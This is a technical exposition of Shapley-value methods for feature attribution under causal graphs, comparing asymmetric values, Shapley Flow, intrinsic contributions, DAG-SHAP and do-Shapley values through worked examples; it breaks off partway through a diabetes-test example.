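The weights can also put effects before causes. $X_2$ then gets all 6 and $X_1$ gets nothing, because someone who knows $x_2$ already knows the output. Frye and colleagues use a version of this reversed order to look for discrimination. Suppose men and women apply to different university departments, some departments are harder to get into, and the university regards this as fair. Adding the department before sex gives sex credit only for the influence that the choice of department does not account for.

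The case against symmetry starts from features that carry the same information. If one feature is an exact copy of another, symmetry forces an equal split, even if the user knows which is the original. Putting causes first gives the original all the credit. The other three properties, efficiency, linearity and the null-player property, still hold, but they hold for any weighting of the feature orders, so the user's causal knowledge has to determine the shares. That knowledge can be quite limited. A user who knows only that age comes before everything else can put age first and weight the remaining orders equally.

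In one experiment, they again trained a neural network to predict incomes above $50,000 from census records. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include education and marital status. They averaged the shares over the whole dataset, which divided up the model's accuracy among the features. The model was right 85% of the time, and 76% of people were in the larger income class. Sex had a fairly small share under ordinary conditional values, but the largest of any feature when causes went first, at roughly 3% of the accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, so it received credit for that information when it joined before those features.

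This 3% includes every association between sex and the later features, whatever produced it, because the value function is conditional. It is therefore not the effect of sex on income, or even on the model's output. Heskes and colleagues point out a problem that arises when a hidden common cause links two features. No order between them is known, so asymmetric values use both orders and give $X_1$ a share of 1 in the example, although setting $X_1$ would change nothing. Replacing the conditional value function with the causal one corrects this share to 0. When $X_1$ does cause $X_2$, the two value functions give the same asymmetric values.

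### An arrow with no strength

Dropping symmetry has a cost, which Heskes and colleagues show with the XOR function. Its two inputs are each 0 or 1, and its output is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the inputs are independent and each is 1 half the time. Learning one of them says nothing about the output, so

$$v(\emptyset) = v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = \tfrac12, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 1$$

for a case in which they differ. Whichever input joins second gets the whole 1/2, and averaging over both orders gives each a share of 1/4.

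Now an analyst draws an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ and gives it a strength of zero. The data, the model and all four values of $v$ stay the same. But the arrow permits only the order with $X_1$ first, so the shares change from $(1/4, 1/4)$ to $(0, 1/2)$.

Heskes and colleagues also let the strength of the link vary. With strength $\varepsilon$, each of the two matching pairs of inputs has probability $(1+\varepsilon)/4$. For the case $(0,0)$, whose output is 0, the shares are

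$$\text{causal: } \left(-\tfrac14,\; -\tfrac14 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right), \qquad \text{asymmetric: } \left(0,\; -\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right).$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the causal values approach −1/4 each, which is also the answer when there is no causal arrow between the features. The asymmetric values approach 0 and −1/2, so they jump when the arrow is removed. The same jump appeared in neural networks trained on 100 points at a time.

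This is a practical problem because people often know which of two features came first but not whether the first affects the second. They could then get very different explanations depending on whether they assume it does.

The shares of 0 and 1/2 make sense if they describe how the forecast changed as information arrived. The first input left the forecast at 1/2, and the second raised it to 1. Heskes and colleagues therefore think that putting causes first may be preferable when the features have a clear order in time, but they consider symmetric values much less sensitive to mistakes in the graph.

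### Crediting arrows instead of features

Wang and colleagues avoid choosing between a cause and its effect by giving credit to the arrows of the causal graph. Their method, Shapley Flow, compares the case being explained with a reference case, and averages over many reference cases if the user wants a population baseline. An arrow that is switched off still passes on the reference value of the variable it comes from. The calculation goes as follows:

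1. Start with every variable at its reference value.
2. Pass a source's actual value along one of its outgoing arrows, and follow the consequences all the way to the output before trying another arrow.
3. Credit any change in the output to every arrow on the path that produced it.
4. Repeat this with the arrows in different orders, and average the credits.

Wang and colleagues also give each feature a noise node, representing everything outside the graph that affects that feature. In the example, $X_2 = 0.5X_1 + N_2$, with $N_2 = 2$. When the reference case is all zeros, the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ gets a credit of 2, the arrow from $N_2$ to $X_2$ gets 4, and the arrow from $X_2$ to the output gets 6.

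The outgoing arrows add up to 2 for $X_1$ and 6 for $X_2$. The total of 8 is too high because it counts twice the 2 units that $X_2$ inherits from $X_1$. The arrows crossing any cut that separates the sources from the output add up to the correct total, 6. A cut just after the sources crosses arrows worth 2 and 4, which are the shares from putting causes first. A cut just before the model crosses only the arrow worth 6, which gives the marginal values. So in this framework, the two rules differ in where they cut the graph.

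Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies four conditions on the credit assigned to arrows. Three extend Shapley's efficiency, linearity and null-player properties, with efficiency required at every cut. The fourth, boundary consistency, requires an arrow in two cuts to have the same credit in both.

The noise nodes also solve the XOR problem. $X_1$ and the noise of $X_2$ are both sources, so neither has to come before the other. An arrow of zero strength has no effect, so the two sources still get 1/4 each.

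Wang and colleagues explained a model's predicted risk for a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old. The model predicts survival from 18 measurements of 9,932 people. Age had a marginal value of 0.10 and an asymmetric value of 0.16. Shapley Flow shows that these differ because age also raises the prediction through blood pressure. The conditional value was −0.26, as if being older were protective. The 40-year-old's magnesium level is typical of someone older, so learning their age after their magnesium level lowers the expected risk.

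Asymmetric values also had a fault in this example. Serum protein had a marginal value of −0.09 but an asymmetric value of zero, because the credit went to a variable called "blood protein". The researchers had added that variable to the graph to group related measurements, and the model doesn't use it as an input. When causes go first, a feature's credit can therefore depend on which other variables someone chose to put upstream of it in the graph.

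Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on linear models. They report that Shapley Flow had zero error on both direct and indirect effects, while each of the other methods was wrong on at least one. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a method that returns one number per feature cannot match two different quantities.

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) introduced a related method, recursive Shapley values, which works from the top of the graph down. It first divides a change in the outcome among the sources that changed. It then divides each source's credit among its outgoing arrows, according to how much of that credit the source would lose if an arrow failed to pass on the change. It repeats this step at every variable further down, so the credit flowing into a variable equals the credit flowing out.

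Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, give the example

$$X_2 = 2X_1, \qquad X_3 = 3X_1, \qquad Y = 5X_1 + X_2 + X_3 .$$

Raising $X_1$ from 0 to 1 raises $Y$ by 10. Of this increase, 5 is the direct effect of $X_1$, 2 comes through $X_2$, and 3 comes through $X_3$. In any linear system, the method gives the same answer as multiplying the coefficients along each path, a technique that dates from 1918.

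Credit is harder to divide when features interact. If $X_2 = X_1$ and $Y = X_1X_2$, raising $X_1$ from 0 to 1 raises $Y$ from 0 to 1. If the change reaches $Y$ only by the direct route, $Y$ is $1 \times 0 = 0$, and if it reaches $Y$ only through $X_2$, $Y$ is $0 \times 1 = 0$. The usual measures of direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, even though $Y$ rises by 1. Recursive Shapley values give each route 1/2, because they average over the two orders in which the routes can be opened, and the route opened second produces the whole increase.

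For $f = 2x_2$, raising $X_1$ from 0 to 2 raises the expected output by 2, entirely through $X_2$. The calculation excludes the other 4 units unless the user also makes the noise term a source.

Singal and Michailidis describe the aim of such shares as dividing responsibility fairly after the fact, which is different from predicting what an intervention would achieve. In their example, 100 fishermen overfish a lake, though 10 would have been enough to kill off the fish. Each fisherman gets 1/100 of the responsibility, even though no single fisherman could have saved the fish by staying home.

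### What a variable adds to its causes

Suppose a late train makes a connecting train wait, and that train delays a third. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways to measure how much of the third train's delay is due to the second. One compares the actual delay with the delay if the second train had run on time. The other compares it with the delay if the second train had added nothing to the lateness it got from the first. They call the result of this second comparison the train's intrinsic contribution.

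The definition requires a structural causal model whose noise terms are all independent. Substituting the equations into one another writes the target as a function of noise alone,

$$X_n = F_n(N_1, \dots, N_n) .$$

The noise terms are then the players in a Shapley calculation, and a coalition's value is how much knowing its noise terms reduces uncertainty about $X_n$. Uncertainty can be measured by variance or, for discrete variables, entropy.

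In the running example, let both features have variance 1. Then $X_2 = 0.5X_1 + N_2$, where $N_2$ has variance 0.75, and the output is

$$2X_2 = X_1 + 2N_2 .$$

Its variance is 4, of which $X_1$ contributes 1 and $X_2$ contributes 3. These numbers describe the whole population, not the case $(2, 3)$. Applying the same split to the output for that case gives $2 + 2 \times 2$, so the contributions are again 2 and 4.

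The contrast with causal Shapley values is clearest when one feature is an exact copy of another. If $X_2$ repeats $X_1$, it has no noise of its own and contributes nothing. But when Janzing and colleagues adapted causal Shapley values to measure uncertainty, they found that the copy gets some of the credit, because setting the copy alone removes uncertainty about the target.

Intrinsic contributions depend on which variables the graph includes. If the analyst leaves out $X_1$, its influence becomes part of $X_2$'s noise, and $X_2$ gets all 4 units of variance. Janzing and colleagues accept this consequence, since someone who sees only the last version of a jointly written document may similarly credit its final author with every section.

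The need for equations is more troublesome, because data and a graph together don't determine them. Let $N$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of another binary variable $X$. Setting $Y$ to the XOR of $X$ and $N$ produces the same data on $X$ and $Y$ as setting $Y = N$. If $X$ is also 1 half the time, its contribution to $Y$ is half a bit of information in the first case and zero in the second. Janzing and colleagues defend the difference by comparing $X$ to a message and $N$ to a secret key. The encrypted text looks unrelated to the message, but the message helped to produce it. That is a good reason to want the true equations, but someone who has only the data can't tell which contribution is right.

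### Intervening on one arrow at a time

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose DAG-SHAP in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. The method combines credit for arrows with shares that add up over the features. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows never lead in a circle.) An edge intervention fixes the value that one arrow passes on and leaves the other arrows alone. For example, the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ could carry the actual value of $X_1$ while the arrow from $X_1$ to the model still carries a random one.

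The arrows join one at a time, and an arrow into a variable must join before the arrows out of it. An arrow's credit is the average change in the expected output when it joins, and a feature's share is the total credit of its outgoing arrows.

Sun and colleagues want an attribution method to have four properties:

- **Causality:** the shares depend on the effects of interventions and not on correlations.
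- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the output minus the baseline.
- **Externality:** a feature can gain credit by joining after its own effects, so that it benefits from working together with them.
- **Exogeneity:** a feature gets credit only for its own influence, not for what it inherited.

They compare eight methods and find that only DAG-SHAP has all four properties. Asymmetric values fail on externality because a cause never joins after its effect. Shapley Flow fails on efficiency, which is true if one adds up the outgoing arrows of every feature, as the total of 8 showed. They also object that Shapley Flow lets only source variables make a contribution of their own. This applies only to graphs without the noise nodes that Wang and colleagues added, which let every feature make one. The comparison doesn't prove that no other method could have the four properties, whereas Shapley's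 theorem proved that only his method has the properties he chose.

For $f = 2x_2$, the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ joins first and adds 2, and the arrow from $X_2$ to the model adds the remaining 4. DAG-SHAP therefore agrees with the asymmetric values.

For the XOR function with an arrow of zero strength from $X_1$ to $X_2$, DAG-SHAP has three arrows and three permitted orders. The arrow from $X_2$ to the model comes after the one from $X_1$ to the model in two of the three orders. The later of these two arrows gets the whole 1/2, so the shares are 1/6 for $X_1$ and 1/3 for $X_2$. Without the zero-strength arrow, they would be 1/4 each. DAG-SHAP therefore has the same instability as asymmetric values, but the change is a third as large.

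### The evidence for DAG-SHAP

The paper's toy example is the model $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. $X_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus an independent term with the same distribution. For the input $(1, 2)$, Sun and colleagues calculate causal values of 3/4 for $X_1$ and 5/4 for $X_2$, and DAG-SHAP values of 3/2 and 1/2. They call the causal values misleading because, in their view, $X_1$ affects the output both directly and through $X_2$, so it should get more credit.

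However, the calculation mixes two baselines. It starts from an output of 0, as if both inputs were 0, but fills in absent values with draws from the population, where the average output is 1. The first arrow to join gets credit for this gap as well as for its own effect, and that arrow always belongs to $X_1$.

| Baseline used throughout | Causal values | DAG-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | (1/4, 3/4) | (1/2, 1/2) |
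| All zeros | (1/2, 3/2) | (1, 1) |

If either baseline is used consistently, DAG-SHAP gives the two features equal credit, which is sensible because the output is always the sum of $X_1$ and the independent term, and both are equally far above their reference values. The two methods still disagree, but the example gives no reason to think that $X_1$ deserves more credit than $X_2$.

Sun and colleagues then tested five methods on a simulated dataset, census records, and wage data with IQ, education and years in the current job as features. They had no independent standard for the correct shares, so they built one. They split each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, calculated asymmetric causal values for the copies, and added these up. The table gives the mean absolute distance from this benchmark when the model is a neural network.

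| Method | Simulated data | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also came closest with boosted trees, even after an adjustment for sampling error. But once every copy has a single arrow, crediting the copies in causal order is practically the same as crediting the arrows in that order, which is how DAG-SHAP works. The errors therefore show that the software calculates what it should and that the other methods calculate something else, but not which method divides credit correctly.

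### Is it incoherent to set an effect without its cause?

Sun and colleagues' strongest criticism of causal Shapley values is about the orders in which $X_2$ joins first, where the calculation sets $X_2$ to its actual value while $X_1$ stays random. In their example, $X_1$ is 0.2 and $X_2$ is 0.8. They argue that forcing $X_2$ to 0.8 without $X_1 = 0.2$ is not a coherent intervention, because part of the 0.8 came from the 0.2.

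A defender can reply that an intervention does cut a variable off from its causes. For example, a heater can warm a greenhouse to 25 degrees in any season. Sun and colleagues also describe the problem, mistakenly, as causal reversal, the fault they find in conditional values. Setting $X_2$ does not change the distribution of $X_1$.

DAG-SHAP also uses the combination that they object to. In one of its three orders, the arrow from $X_2$ to the model joins before the arrow from $X_1$. The model then receives the actual $x_2$ with a random $X_1$, and in the toy example the expected output is 2, the same as after $do(X_2 = 2)$. Another order begins with the arrow from $X_1$ to the model, so the model receives one value of $X_1$ while $X_2$ responds to a different one, which nobody could bring about by acting on $X_1$ in the world.

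The criticism holds for some features. Pulse pressure, one of the measurements in the survival model, is the difference between systolic and diastolic blood pressure, so nobody can change it without changing at least one of them. Causal values, like marginal values, can also rely on impossible inputs. In the toy example, $X_2$ can be 2 only if $X_1$ is 1, yet the calculation combines $X_2 = 2$ with a random $X_1$.

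The remaining disagreement is about which interventions to consider. Janzing and colleagues contrast standard interventions with structure-preserving ones, which leave a variable's equation in place and replace only its noise. If the second train could have left without waiting, it makes sense to attribute its whole delay to it, and a standard intervention represents that possibility. If it had to wait, only the delay it added should be attributed to it. Causal Shapley values are coherent if standard interventions are the ones to consider. They give a feature credit for influence inherited from its causes, on the assumption that someone could have overridden that influence.

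### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the chain, and to XOR with the empty arrow. Pairs give the shares of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

| Rule | Chain, $f = 2x_2$ | XOR, output 1 | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley | (1, 5) | (1/4, 1/4) | How much does setting each feature matter, averaged over what else is already set? |
| Asymmetric, causes first | (2, 4) | (0, 1/2) | How did the prediction change as each feature became known in causal order? |
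| Asymmetric, effects first | (0, 6) | (1/2, 0) | What does a cause add for someone who already knows its effects? |
| Shapley Flow | 2 from $X_1$ to $X_2$, 4 from noise to $X_2$, 6 from $X_2$ to the model | 0, 1/4 and 1/4 on the same arrows, 1/4 from $X_1$ to the model | How much of the output depends on each link? |
| Recursive Shapley | 2, all through $X_2$ | No expected change to divide | By what routes did a change in the source reach the output? |
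| Intrinsic contribution | 1 and 3, out of a variance of 4 | 1/8 and 1/8, out of a variance of 1/4 | How much variation does each feature add to what it inherits? |
| DAG-SHAP | (2, 4) | (1/6, 1/3) | How much of this output came from each feature's own part, counting its interactions with its effects? |

Several rules agree on the chain because it is linear. Asymmetric values with causes first, DAG-SHAP and the flow out of the noise nodes always give the same shares when the model and all the links between features are linear and the noise terms are independent. Causal Shapley values differ from these three even in the simplest linear chain, so before calculating anything, a user has to decide whether a feature should get credit for what it inherited from its causes.

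## Can Shapley values measure effects on the outcome itself?

A subscription company wants to know what makes customers renew, not what makes a model predict renewal. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, proposed do-Shapley values for questions of this kind. Their motivating example is the causal graph behind the simulated customers of Dillon and colleagues. Their value function is the one for causal Shapley values, with the real outcome in place of the model's output:

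$$v(S) = E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] .$$

That change makes the values much harder to calculate. A trained model gives an output for any combination of features, including one that no customer ever had. For customers' decisions, the company only has records of what happened, and must work out from them what would have happened under each intervention.

The do-Shapley values of $Y$ equal the causal Shapley values of $f$ under three conditions: the model returns the true average outcome for every combination of features, no variable missing from the model affects both a feature and the outcome, and the outcome doesn't affect any feature. The example of the holiday town's hotels violates the second condition because the season was missing from the model.

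Researchers don't use the names "causal Shapley value" and "do-Shapley value" consistently. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) use them interchangeably in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, so readers have to check whether a paper averages $f$ or $Y$.

### Axioms about interventions

Jung and colleagues measure the outcome from its overall average, so that $E[Y] = 0$, and ask for four properties:

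- **Perfect assignment:** the shares add up to $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$, the expected outcome after setting every feature.
- **Causal irrelevance:** a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whatever else someone has set.
- **Causal symmetry:** two features get equal shares if setting one always has the same effect on the outcome as setting the other.
- **Causal approximation:** the shares of any coalition's members add up to roughly the effect of setting that coalition. More exactly, for some positive weights $\omega(S)$, the shares minimise

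$$\sum_S \omega(S)\Bigl(E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2 .$$

They prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. They consider this significant because the axioms don't assume any particular value function. But every axiom refers to the outcome after an intervention, so the theorem gives no reason to use do-Shapley values when the goal is to learn what a feature reveals about the outcome.

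Causal irrelevance rules out conditional values, which can give credit to a feature that is only correlated with a real cause. Causal symmetry can require giving a feature credit for variation it inherits from its cause, which is disputed. Suppose $X_2$ is an exact copy of its cause $X_1$, and $X_1$ affects the outcome only through $X_2$. Setting either feature has the same effect, so symmetry requires equal shares, whereas intrinsic contributions give $X_2$ nothing. Jung and colleagues, including Janzing and Blöbaum, who also worked on intrinsic contributions, use a similar chain to argue that intrinsic contributions lack this property.

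### Adjusting for age

In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues use a graph of employees' age, education, seniority and salary. The numerical example here is simpler and leaves out seniority for now. It assumes that age affects both education and salary, and that education affects salary. Half of the employees are older. The table gives average salaries in thousands.

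| Age group | Without a degree | With a degree | Proportion with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 30 | 40 | 60% |
| Older | 50 | 60 | 20% |

Three quarters of the employees with degrees are younger, so their average salary is $0.75 \times 40 + 0.25 \times 60 = 45$. If every employee had a degree, half of them would still be older, and the average would be $0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 60 = 50$. This is back-door adjustment, the same calculation as for the hotels, with age in place of the season:

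$$v(\{\text{education}\}) = \sum_a P(a)\,E[Y \mid a, \text{degree}] = 50 .$$

For an older employee with a degree, the other three values need no adjustment. The overall average is 44, the average for older employees is 52, and the average for older employees with degrees is 60. No intervention can change someone's age, but nothing in the graph affects age either, so the calculation can use the average for older employees. The do-Shapley values are

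$$\phi_{\text{education}} = \tfrac12\left[(50 - 44) + (60 - 52)\right] = 7, \qquad \phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac12\left[(52 - 44) + (60 - 50)\right] = 9 .$$

Now add seniority, and suppose that age and education both affect it and that all three features affect salary directly. With $a$, $e$ and $s$ for the employee's age, education and seniority, each coalition needs its own formula:

| Features set | Expected salary |
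|---|---|
| Age | $E[Y \mid a]$ |
| Education | $\sum_{a'} P(a')\,E[Y \mid a', e]$ |
| Seniority | $\sum_{a',e'} P(a', e')\,E[Y \mid a', e', s]$ |
| Age and education | $E[Y \mid a, e]$ |
| Age and seniority | $\sum_{e'} P(e' \mid a)\,E[Y \mid a, e', s]$ |
| Education and seniority | $\sum_{a'} P(a')\,E[Y \mid a', e, s]$ |
| All three | $E[Y \mid a, e, s]$ |

The formula for education leaves out seniority, because a degree may raise pay by leading to promotion. The formula for seniority has to include education, because education confounds the effect of seniority on pay.

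### A hidden confounder

Suppose family wealth, which the company doesn't record, helps people both to get degrees and to find better-paid work. Then the four coalitions that include education have no formula. The other coalitions still have formulas, but they aren't enough to calculate any feature's share. Even the shares of seniority and age depend on how much each adds once education is set.

More data would not help. Witter and colleagues show this with two models in which a hidden $U$ may affect both $X$ and $Y$. In both models $X = U$, and $U$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcomes are

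$$Y = X - U + \varepsilon \quad \text{in the first model,} \qquad Y = \varepsilon \quad \text{in the second.}$$

Because $X$ always equals $U$ in the records, the first two terms cancel, and both models produce the same data. But if someone sets $X$ to 1, $U$ stays at its average of 0, so $Y$ averages 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. The company in the discount example had the same problem because its customers' need was unrecorded.

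Established algorithms can decide whether a given effect is identifiable, but with $n$ features there are up to $2^n$ effects to check. Jung and colleagues showed that all the coalition effects are identifiable if no chain of hidden confounders connects a feature to a variable it directly affects. A program can check this condition quickly, but some graphs that fail it are still usable. Parafita and colleagues instead checked each coalition as the calculation reached it and stopped at the first failure, which could come after hours of work.

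Witter and colleagues prove that if each of the $n$ single-feature effects is identifiable, so is the effect of every coalition. An analyst therefore needs to check only those $n$ effects, and can do so before training any model. In the salary graph with family wealth, the check fails because the effect of education is not identifiable.

They also state the converse, that a single failure makes every feature's do-Shapley value unidentifiable. That is too strong. Take the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$ with a hidden confounder of $X_2$ and $Y$. The effect of setting $X_2$ is unidentifiable, but once $X_2$ is set, setting $X_1$ as well changes nothing. Hence $v(\{1,2\}) = v(\{2\})$, and the unknown values cancel:

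$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \tfrac12\left[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\right] = \tfrac12\left[E[Y \mid x_1] - E[Y]\right] .$$

The data do determine the share of $X_1$. They don't determine the share of $X_2$, so the attribution as a whole still fails.

An effect can also be identifiable in principle but impossible to estimate from a particular dataset. If no older employee had a degree, the 60 in the salary table would be missing and we could not make the adjustment.

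### Estimating each coalition separately

Jung and colleagues estimate the formula for each coalition in three ways, described below for the effect of education in the two-feature salary example.

*Inverse probability weighting* gives more weight to people whose education is unusual for their age. Each younger employee with a degree has a weight of 1/0.6, and each older one a weight of 1/0.2. Younger employees with degrees make up 30% of the staff and older ones 10%, so the estimate is

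$$\frac{0.3 \times 40}{0.6} + \frac{0.1 \times 60}{0.2} = 50 .$$

*Outcome regression* predicts what every employee would earn with a degree and averages the predictions, which again gives 50.

*Double machine learning* starts with the regression and adds a weighted average of its errors. Suppose the regression wrongly predicts 45 for everyone with a degree, whatever their age. On its own it would give 45. The correction is

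$$\frac{0.3 \times (40 - 45)}{0.6} + \frac{0.1 \times (60 - 45)}{0.2} = -2.5 + 7.5 = 5 ,$$

which brings the estimate back to 50. If instead the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero and the weights do no harm. The method therefore needs only one of its two models to be correct, a property called double robustness.

Jung and colleagues tested these estimators on three graphs of three features each, using randomly sampled feature orders and 50 simulated datasets of up to 1,000 rows. The three methods were about equally accurate at first. When the researchers gave the fitted models errors that shrank only slowly as the data grew, double machine learning was the most accurate. It also approached the right answer when they deliberately misspecified either the regression or the weights.

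They then compared how the methods rank the features. On the three graphs, the rank correlation with the true do-Shapley values was 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 for double machine learning, and −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for conditional values. The negative correlations mean that conditional values tended to rank the features in reverse order on two of the graphs. In these simulations, conditional values were therefore often misleading about what affects the outcome, although each ranking covered only three features.

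The estimators are less general than the theory. Jung and colleagues develop them for only two kinds of graph, those without hidden confounders and those in which the features do not affect one another, and assume that the features are discrete.

### One model for every coalition

Parafita and colleagues wanted to avoid deriving and fitting a separate formula for each coalition. Their method takes three steps:

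1. Give each variable in the causal graph an adjustable function of its direct causes and random noise, usually a neural network.
2. Train these functions until they generate data with the same distribution as the real data.
3. For each coalition, fix its features at their values, generate the other variables in causal order, and average the resulting outcomes.

If an effect is identifiable, the trained functions need not match the real ones, because every model that reproduces the graph and the observed distribution gives the same answer. The identifiability check is essential because the trained model also returns a number when the effect is not identifiable. Trained on the data from Witter and colleagues' example, it could match either of the two models and return an effect of 1 or 0 without any warning.

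To measure accuracy, Parafita and colleagues generated data from known equations with five features and repeated the experiment 30 times. The models that reproduced the distribution best also gave the most accurate do-Shapley values. Linear equations fitted the data poorly and gave poor attributions, while flexible neural networks came close to the true values, even when two features shared a hidden confounder. Marginal values differed clearly from the true do-Shapley values.

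This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real task. Parafita and colleagues first trained a model to predict the outcome, then used its output in place of the outcome. The experiment shows that the method can recover effects among the features, but not how well it recovers their effects on a noisy outcome. They did not compare it with Jung and colleagues' estimators, because those need manual work for each coalition. They also acknowledge that their method is not doubly robust, so errors in the trained model can pass into the attributions.

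### Coalitions with the same value

In the chain, the unknown values cancelled because setting $X_1$ has no further effect once $X_2$ is set. Both recent papers use this fact to save time, since one calculation serves for both $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$. In general, a program can drop a feature from a coalition if the coalition's other features block all of that feature's paths to the outcome.

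Parafita and colleagues reduce each sampled coalition in this way and store its value for reuse. They tested this on random graphs with up to 20 features. When each possible arrow had a 10% chance of being present, the method needed about a tenth of the coalition values for the larger graphs. In a timing test with somewhat denser graphs, it was about ten times as fast as calculating every value from scratch, and twice as fast as storing values without first reducing the coalitions.

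The gain was much smaller with 100 features. Training took 16 seconds, and explaining one case with 1,000 random orders took 21 minutes, compared with 26 minutes when the program stored nothing. With so many possible coalitions, few of the sampled ones reduce to a coalition that has come up before. There is no gain if every feature affects the outcome directly, because no feature can block another.

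Witter and colleagues, who include Parafita and Garriga, find the groups of equal-valued coalitions in advance. Their algorithm starts with the coalition of all the features and removes, one at a time, each feature that still has an unblocked path to the outcome. Every removal leads to a different group, and repeating the step reaches all of them without listing every coalition. The share of feature $i$ is then a weighted sum with one term per group,

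$$\phi_i = \sum_c w_i(c)\,v(c) ,$$

where the weight $w_i(c)$ depends only on the group's smallest and largest coalitions. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. A chain of ten features has 1,024 coalitions but only 11 groups, one for each feature that could be the last one set and one for the empty coalition. In the worst case, every coalition is a group of its own.

When there are too many groups to evaluate them all, a second algorithm evaluates a new group with each calculation and estimates the shares from the results. Witter and colleagues tested it on causal models learned from real datasets. Its error was lower than that of two leading general-purpose estimators, and several orders of magnitude lower as the number of calculations approached the number of groups. Once it had evaluated every group, its answers were exact except for rounding error. The other estimators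 still had visible errors after twice as many calculations.

"Exact" here refers to the arithmetic. The datasets came without known causal graphs, so the researchers used an algorithm to estimate each graph, fitted equations to it, and treated the result as the truth. The experiment shows that the method computes the do-Shapley values of a given causal model very accurately, but it doesn't test whether that model describes the world.

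### Dividing a joint effect

Even an exact do-Shapley value may not be the number someone needs when deciding what to change. Do-Shapley values divide the effect of setting *all* the features to their values in one case, and a feature's share need not equal the effect of changing that feature alone.

An interaction between two features shows this most clearly. Suppose a plot of land yields 10 sacks of grain if it has both irrigation and fertiliser, and nothing otherwise. Half the plots have irrigation and half have fertiliser, independently of each other, so the average yield is 2.5. For a plot with both,

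$$v(\emptyset) = 2.5, \qquad v(\{\text{irrigation}\}) = v(\{\text{fertiliser}\}) = 5, \qquad v(\{\text{both}\}) = 10 ,$$

and each feature's share is $\tfrac12[(5 - 2.5) + (10 - 5)] = 3.75$. No single change to the irrigation has this effect:

| Change | Effect on average yield |
|---|---|
| Irrigate every plot, leaving fertiliser as it is | +2.5 |
| Irrigate every plot after fertilising them all | +5 |
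| Stop irrigating a plot that has both | −10 |

On a plot with fertiliser but no irrigation, the shares are 1.25 for the fertiliser and −3.75 for the lack of irrigation. The fertiliser gets positive credit even though removing it from that plot would make no difference.

A feature's share can differ from its effect even when features don't interact. In the salary example, a degree adds 10 to the average salary in both age groups, but its share is 7. The calculation compares having a degree with the usual mix of people with and without one, so it counts only the gain for people who lack a degree. People without a degree make up 60% of all employees and 80% of older ones, so the gains are 6 and 8, and the share is their average, 7. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$, the share of $X_1$ is half of its total effect, as with causal values.

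Witter and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that do-Shapley values strictly isolate a feature's total causal effect. They suggest a user could conclude from such a value that prescribing prednisone lowered a patient's reported pain by two points. The value would support that conclusion only if the drug's effect did not depend on the other features or pass through any of them, and if the comparison were with the usual mix of prescriptions. Sun and colleagues are more careful about their own method, and distinguish attribution for a single case from estimating causal effects in a population.

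The shares also describe an expected outcome, not what happened to a particular person. If the older employee with a degree earns 66, age and education account for the difference of 16 between the average salary of 44 and the expected salary of 60, but not for the remaining 6. Parafita and colleagues prove that this remainder can be assigned to random noise without changing the other shares, provided that the noise is simply added to the outcome and no hidden confounder affects the outcome.

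A farmer deciding whether to irrigate every plot needs only the first number in the table, +2.5, and calculating it requires identifying only one effect.

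## Why can a feature unrelated to the outcome receive credit?

A doctor reading a blood test wants to know whether the patient has diabetes, not what would cause or cure it. High blood glucose is the doctor's best clue, but do-Shapley values give it no credit because it is an effect of the disease, and lowering it for an hour would not cure the patient. Conditional Shapley values seem better suited to diagnosis because they measure what each feature reveals about the disease. But they can also give credit to a feature that reveals nothing by itself and has no effect on the disease.

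### A large breakfast and a low risk of diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who should have fasted before a glucose test but ate breakfast. Let $Y$ be 1 if the patient has type 2 diabetes and 0 otherwise, $C$ the carbohydrates in the breakfast, and $G$ the glucose reading. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes whatever they ate, $C$ has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and

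$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U ,$$

where $U$ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes adds 40 to the reading, and so does a breakfast with $C = 100$. The causal graph is

diabetes → glucose ← breakfast,

so glucose is a collider.

Consider a patient with a reading of 140 who ate a breakfast with $C = 100$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=1 \mid G) = \sigma(0.2\,G - 27.535), \qquad P(Y=1 \mid G, C) = \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G - 0.4C) - 43.735\bigr),$$

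where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability.

| Known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| Breakfast | 0.15 |
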